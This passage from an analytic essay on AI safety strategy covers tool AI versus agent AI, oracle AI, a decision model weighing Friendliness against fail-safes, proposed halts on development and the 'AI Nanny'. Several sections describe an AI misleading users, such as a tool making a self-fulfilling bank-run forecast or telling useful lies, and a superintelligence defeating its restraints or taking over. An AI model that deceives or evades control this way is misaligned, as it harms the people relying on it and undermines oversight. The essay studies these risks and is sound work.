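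Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test and adjust them. The builders might formalise their values wrongly, or formalise them correctly and find that the values themselves lead to catastrophe. The goals might also be fine but the AI's picture of the world might be mistaken, in a way that shows up only after it has changed a great deal. He quoted Dai's warning that a safety proof could fail in the same ways as proofs in cryptography. Since the institute held that a small error in the goals would be disastrous, he thought it was proposing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

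Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent program could work the same way. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only explains the calculation to the user. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Such a tool might help people work out how to build a Friendly agent.

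In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) agreed that a planner that never modifies itself would avoid one part of the problem. He thought most of the rest would remain, because the program would still need to understand what the user wants, predict what each plan would cause, search for good plans and explain them. Explaining may be the hardest of these. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may not be able to check even that the protein folds as predicted.

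The obvious remedy, having the tool choose plans and explanations that people understand, makes it select its words for their effect on the listener. If designers score it by the accuracy of its forecasts, it could announce that a sound bank is about to collapse, and the forecast would come true when customers panicked and withdrew their money. If they score it by how well things turn out, it might say something false that leads people to take the actions it rates best. Yudkowsky objected that an instruction only to make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody turns it into mathematics.

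This weakens Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to mislead, but it doesn't make tools as dangerous as agents. A program that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also act. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that question-answering AIs are not particularly safe, since people may fall into traps or become dependent on them, but are strictly safer than general AIs.

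How safe it is to rely on an AI's answers depends on the questions. Yampolskiy and Fox describe a scientist who has thought of two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. If one of them works, a scientist who chooses at random finds it after 4.5 years on average. An honest AI that identifies the right cure reduces this to three years, and a dishonest AI increases it to six. The dishonest AI can only cause a delay, because a human invented both cures and will test them. But people mostly want superintelligence for answers they could not have thought of, and those are much harder to check.

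Karnofsky also expected most software to keep working as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of it already acted without asking anyone, from the systems that adjust a car's fuel mix to programs that trade shares in microseconds. Yudkowsky has turned out to be closer to the truth. Many people use chatbots as tools, but according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers increasingly deploy AI as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy. Karnofsky had an answer to the argument that competition would push developers toward agents. He said a programmer reckless enough to release a powerful agent for quick gain would probably also ignore the theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop people from launching such agents.

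### When delay makes failure worse

All of these proposals assume that it is good to put off a failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, published in 2025, argue that it may not be. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her is a mistake. Their argument about AI has the same form:

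1. AI will at some point fail badly, for example by directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect things to go worse as a result.

If the harm that AI could do doubles every year, a measure that delays the first failure from the third year to the sixth makes that failure eight times as harmful. This argument applies to AI because, as *AI Survival Stories* also argues, developers whose systems seem safe go on to build stronger ones. It doesn't apply to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make it more powerful the next year.

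Failure might not be certain if safety improves faster than danger grows, because the yearly risk would then keep shrinking and the total might stay small. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that precise control is much harder than causing damage. A small constant risk would eventually lead to failure, as with Ellen and Landry's self-maintaining machinery. How soon depends on where the limit on reliability lies, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne don't show.

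Another reply is that people can limit the damage a failure does. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne object that such measures may make the timing of failure less predictable, which raises the expected harm if harm grows at an increasing rate the longer failure is delayed. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year five then does 25 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to come in year two or year eight, the average harm is 34. They are right about the direction of this effect, but a measure that also halves the damage lowers the average to 17, which is less than the original 25. Whether a given measure helps depends on the sizes of these two effects, which nobody knows.

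The most doubtful step is the inference from a worse first failure to a worse outcome overall. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, doing so makes the first successful attack fifteen times larger, yet it is obviously right. They reply that the later disasters are less certain in the case of AI, and that an early accident might lead people to take precautions that prevent them. That may be so, but their argument then depends on how people respond to accidents, which varies. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but people still drive even though car accidents kill more than a million people a year.

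Chalk is also a poor model for some safety measures. A warning that persuades the climber to come down shortens her fall or prevents it. The alarms that Yudkowsky accepted are meant to work this way, by exposing a bad approach while people can still abandon it. But the same alarms can work like chalk if a developer fixes whatever set them off and then builds a more powerful system.

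## What to do if Friendly AI is possible, impossible or unknown

Remmelt Ellen thought the alignment community was not viable if alignment could not be solved. If that is right, whether Friendly AI can exist matters more than anything else, and fail-safes matter little. A small model can test this, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured them.

Give a world with a Friendly superintelligence the value 1, a disaster the value 0, and a world where nobody ever builds a superintelligence some value *a* in between. Let *q* be the chance that the system people build is Friendly. If it isn't, let *f* be the chance that the fail-safes stop it and put people back in the world without superintelligence. On average, building is then worth q + (1 − q)fa. This is more than *a* if

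q > a(1 − f)/(1 − fa).

If *a* is 0.5 and there are no fail-safes, people should build the system only if it has a better than 50 per cent chance of being Friendly. Fail-safes that work half the time lower this threshold to 33 per cent, and those that work 90 per cent of the time lower it to 9 per cent.

If Friendly AI is impossible, *q* is 0 and building is worth only *fa*, which is less than *a*, or equal to it if the fail-safes are perfect. A proof of impossibility would therefore settle the question against building. Proving that a Friendly AI can exist would leave the question largely open, because people would still have to find one. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that a Friendly AI is possible, and thinks developers would have a 10 per cent chance of building one if it is. Then *q* is 9 per cent, and a proof of existence would raise it only to 10 per cent.

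All this assumes that stopping an unfriendly AI only returns people to where they started. But a contained AI might do useful work, such as suggesting drugs that people could test for themselves. If a world with such an AI is worth *c*, which is more than *a*, building is worth q + (1 − q)fc. Even at q = 0, building now is the better choice if *f* is greater than a/c.

| Chance that the fail-safes work | Friendliness needed if a stopped AI is useless | Friendliness needed if a contained AI is worth 0.7 |
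|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 9% | None |

With a = 0.5 and c = 0.7, building an AI that is certainly unfriendly is worthwhile only if the fail-safes work at least 71 per cent of the time. Whether a Friendly AI can exist is therefore the question that matters most only if people could gain nothing extra from an AI they don't trust.

In the model, better fail-safes can also lead to more disasters. If *q* is 10 per cent, a developer without fail-safes should not build, and nothing goes wrong. With fail-safes that work 90 per cent of the time, the same developer should just barely go ahead, accepting a 9 per cent chance of disaster. That decision is a loss for anyone who values the world without superintelligence at 0.6 instead of 0.5. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises a similar worry that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk,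 because selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity.

### What people disagree about

Much of the debate is about *q*. Karnofsky thought it was below 10 per cent even for a design backed by a carefully checked argument, while those who think language models are turning out well would put it much higher. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is in between. In a June 2026 interview introduced by Reed (2026), he thought the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would keep working through the transition to superhuman AI. The dispute over *f* is mainly about whether a superintelligence would find the gaps in its restraints.

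People have argued less about *c*, although what to do if Friendly AI is impossible depends on it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of becoming AGI. They could then run the actual system in a constrained environment, study how it fails and perhaps use it for safety research. He often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

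Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, expects less from this. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on his blog Windows on Theory, he argued that there will be no clear gap between the arrival of the first expert AI researcher and the wide use of powerful AI agents, so the researcher's help will come late. He also doubts that safety depends on one brilliant idea. Good ideas take time to spread. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in a widely used method called MD5 in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020. A reader replied that an AI scientist could have many ideas instead of one. That would help the research but wouldn't make people install the results any faster.

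### How much is never building worth?

The value of *a* can matter more than all the others. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could give them 1,400 by reducing death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. If only the length of their lives counts, *a* is 40/1,400, or about 0.03. Launching a superintelligence immediately then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, *a* is 0.67, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent.

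The 97 per cent figure depends on counting a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later calculations allow for this. He considers only people who already exist, and says that the results do not by themselves support any policy.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was not satisfied with that disclaimer. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the model ignores future generations and assumes preferences very different from most people's. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. The objection about future generations is very important, because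 counting them makes the loss from extinction far greater than 40 years per head.

Whether Friendly AI is possible also affects how long people should wait before launching an AI. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 per cent now and falls by a tenth of its value each year. With Bostrom's figures for lifespans, and no discount for later years, the best time to launch is in about nine years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. After that, deaths from ordinary causes during each further year of waiting would outweigh the reduction in risk. But someone who cares only about the survival of humanity, and puts the risk from other dangers at one in a thousand a year, should wait about 38 years, until the AI risk is below 1 per cent. If Friendly AI is impossible and nobody can contain an unfriendly one, the risk never falls and waiting doesn't help.

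### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy would first settle whether a provably Friendly AI can exist. He calls it standard practice in computer science to show that a problem is solvable before investing resources in it. In his publisher's announcement of a 2024 book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he concludes that nobody should develop AI without a proof that people can control it.

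Computer scientists often first prove that a problem can be solved by solving it. In 2002, three researchers in India published a method that always determines in polynomial time whether a number is prime. Nobody had proved beforehand that such a method existed, and researchers who waited for that proof would never have looked for the method. Research on Friendly AI can't wait until we know whether Friendly AI is possible either, because research is how people would find out.

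Building a superintelligence can wait, though, and here Yampolskiy has a better case. In Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), he and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, argued that companies should have to show their products are safe, rather than the public having to show they are dangerous. They said they would support OpenAI if it stopped developing more powerful models and spent all its computing power on aligning limited ones. Yampolskiy also wants more use of narrow AI, which does one kind of task. According to a talk summary from the Lifeboat Foundation, he thinks it can solve global problems while staying controllable. If he is right, *a* is higher than it looks, since people could have many of the benefits without a superintelligence.

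The usual reply is that engineers rarely wait for proof. A 2016 post on the blog Nintil points out that the Industrial Revolution began with tinkering and little help from science, and predicts that the first superintelligence will arrive in a similar way. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't justify building superintelligence that way. When early steam engines exploded, the survivors learned to build better ones, but nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

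A commenter on the post gave a better version of the reply. He said he was not completely certain that his laptop wouldn't burst into flames as he typed, but he was sure enough, and that similar confidence in an AGI would be impressive. The blog's author agreed that proof might be unnecessary, and gave the example of engineers who design a bridge for 1.5 times the expected load. He thought such a margin would be harder to build into an AI that might change its own goals.

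Yudkowsky was also willing to accept high confidence instead of certainty. In 2013 he and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's plans with Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who was then a biophysicist and now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), records Yudkowsky saying he would happily take a 99.999 per cent chance that a superintelligence will work, but he didn't believe statistical tests could get anyone even to 90. He would trust the next draw from a barrel after a thousand successful draws from it, but he argued that an AI that becomes superintelligent is no longer operating in the conditions it was tested in.

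Yampolskiy thinks he can prove that full control of AI is impossible. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, published in Daily Philosophy, he imagines giving an obedient AI the order "Disobey!" Whatever the AI does, it fails to follow the order. But a butler couldn't follow that order either, and his failure wouldn't harm the household.

Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car is more convincing. A passenger says, "Please stop the car!" One car stops at once in the middle of the motorway, another pulls over at the first safe place, and a third guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. A fourth takes no orders and stops at a gym because it has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise. He concludes that as people give up control, they may become safer from their own mistakes but come to depend on the machine's judgement, so nobody can have both complete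 control and complete safety. Even if he is right, *q* may be well above 0, since a Friendly AI has to be good for people but needn't obey them.

Whether companies should bear the burden of proof depends on what they must prove. If they must prove mathematically that a superintelligence will be safe in the real world, nobody can ever build one, because any such proof rests on assumptions about the world that nobody can prove. If they must instead produce evidence strong enough to convince independent experts, they may one day succeed. Regulators require this kind of evidence before they approve a drug, and the case for requiring it for superintelligence is stronger, because nobody could withdraw a superintelligence that had taken over.

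### Stopping until the problem is solved

MIRI now writes on its website that nobody is on track to solve the alignment problem in time, and that "the only reasonable response" is to halt all AI development until somebody has solved it. When MIRI began in 2000, it aimed instead to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out for MIRI what a halt would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the amount of computation anyone may use to train a model:

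- It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many.
- It would approve and monitor runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.
- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- It would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

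People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the limits because advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but they admit that better algorithms could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist. In June, Anthropic said it would welcome an option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) presents this as an opening, although having the option does not mean that anyone will use it.

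Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, although a 90 per cent chance of Friendliness is far above every threshold in the table. The model compares building with *never* building, whereas they want to build later. If people could stop now and later build a superintelligence with a 99 per cent chance of being Friendly, stopping would be worth up to 0.99, and a 90 per cent chance would no longer be enough to justify building now. This argument works only if Friendly AI is possible. If it isn't, a halt until somebody solves alignment is permanent, and people might keep it up for centuries without learning that Friendly AI is impossible. A permanent halt could still be right, but it would have to be worth more than building even with no prospect of a Friendly AI later.

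Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to go wrong. It might drive the work underground or into military programmes, or require so much surveillance that the world becomes more totalitarian. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. These are reasons to design a halt carefully, and the research limits and chip tracking that Scher and colleagues propose address some of them. The danger from surveillance is harder to avoid, because their agreement depends on finding nearly all of the world's advanced chips.

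The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, similarly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* notes that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreement and only 5 per cent support for the status quo.

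The statement doesn't require a proof, so scientists could reach a consensus from tests, theory and experience together. They must agree not only that a Friendly AI can exist but that the people who build one *will* do it safely, which is a judgement about *q*. The word "controllably" also rules out a machine that is reliably good for people but can't be stopped. The condition about the public is close to Häggström's demand for consent. The hard part will be deciding what counts as a consensus when some of the leading experts work for the companies that want to build one.

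### Safety without a final solution

Barak thinks of safety more as work that has to keep pace with AI's capabilities, whereas the phrase "until alignment is solved" assumes that someone will eventually solve it. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he judges that more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, but that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. He expects progress to come from repeated experiments with honesty, monitoring and controlling large groups of agents. In his earlier post, he wanted developers always to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety.

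Barak uses aviation as an example of what such work can achieve. Only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, though no one "solved" air safety. But it took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre by a factor of about 100, and Barak doesn't think AI developers have that long. AI failures are also harder to count than plane crashes, because a general-purpose AI can fail in so many different ways.

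Casper takes a similar view of politics and institutions in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. One objection is that the challenge can't be never-ending, because machines far more competent than people would soon run the institutions, for better or worse. If so, vigilance matters most in the few decades before that happens. Continuing work makes sense as long as people can still correct their mistakes, but they might lose that ability.

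For Barak, then, the rate of improvement matters much more than whether a perfect Friendly AI can exist. He doesn't want to pause AI development while safety work catches up. He concedes that society's lack of preparation is perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he thinks a pause isn't feasible and doubts that governments would use the time wisely. If he is wrong about feasibility, his own graph, which shows safety falling behind the stakes, is a good reason to slow down.

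### If somebody else builds it

Even a proof of Friendliness might not help if other people build something else. Nintil's post makes this argument in six steps:

1. Nobody will be able to design a provably Friendly AI.
2. Even if somebody could, others might build an AI that doesn't follow the design.
3. AI research is open, so others will probably build a superintelligence soon after the first one.
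4. The first superintelligence will not have time to stop them.
5. There will therefore be a superintelligence that nobody has proved Friendly, whatever researchers do.
6. So research on Friendly AI is possibly futile.

The author later added a note saying he had become more optimistic that Friendly AI is possible. This weakens the first step of the argument, but the other steps lead to the same conclusion even if a proved design exists.

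Yudkowsky shared part of this worry. In the 2013 conversation he said he had never had much hope of giving an AGI project that was about to destroy the world results that would make its AI safe. He thought a project had to work with safety in mind from the beginning. Steinhardt thought that the more technical research was done, the later in the process developers could add safety. If he was right, such research would make rivals more likely to adopt the safe design, because they would not have to start again.

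The argument has a gap between its last two steps. A superintelligence without a proof may still be Friendly, and an unfriendly one may not be able to do much if Friendly ones are already more powerful. Barak illustrates the second point with North Korea, whose weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but which today is poor and isolated because other states are stronger. In his view, what matters is how much of the world's machine intelligence works for defenders. Friendly AI research would then be useful because it would supply the defenders. But this requires that most of the powerful systems are Friendly, and that attack isn't much easier than defence. If a single unfriendly system is enough for disaster, and ten developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of building a Friendly one, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 per cent.

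Rivals also change each developer's choice, because a developer who believes others will build anyway can't choose the world without superintelligence. Suppose *a* is 0.5, the rival has a 10 per cent chance of building a Friendly AI, and neither side has any fail-safes. A more careful developer with a 20 per cent chance may conclude it should build first, although both should stop if they could agree to. If both build and one unfriendly AI is enough for disaster, the chance of a good outcome is 2 per cent, which is lower than if either had built alone. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and mention that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen without him.

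A halt by one country has the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They see this as a reason for a global agreement. Nintil's argument therefore supports controlling who builds AI more than it supports giving up research on how to build it well.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that people can't stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that nobody knows how to build a Friendly AI of vastly superhuman intelligence. He therefore proposed a more modest AI, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, to stop rivals and keep the world safe while people work out what to do next.

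The AI Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Its goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, though that figure is somewhat arbitrary.

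According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger objection that a Nanny would be *harder* to build than an AI that stays Friendly while it improves itself. He was surely right, because a machine that hardly modifies itself avoids the danger of a billion small changes to its goals.

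The specification is no easier, though. To know what an informed majority would oppose, the Nanny must work out what people would want under conditions that don't hold, which is close to the problem Yudkowsky couldn't solve for CEV. Goertzel admitted that nobody could state the Nanny's goals precisely. He wanted it to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood them, but it might misunderstand that instruction too. Fail-safes would not help much either, since a machine that controls the world's robots and cameras is very well placed to defeat them. In the model, *f* is close to 0 and everything depends on *q*.

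Goertzel also expected the task to be manageable for an AI with explicit goals, and perhaps much harder for one whose designers had only a weak understanding of how it represents the world. Today's leading models are of the second kind. He claimed only that the project might be better than the alternatives, not that it was safe. One alternative is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, under which human inspectors would do much of the same work. Inspectors are slower and easier to fool than a Nanny, but governments can replace them.

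In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considered a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever. Such a Nanny would itself be more intelligent than people, and would have to be reliably good for them for as long as they lasted. If Friendly AI is impossible because no machine can be both, people can't have a permanent Nanny either, and would have to guard against superintelligence themselves.
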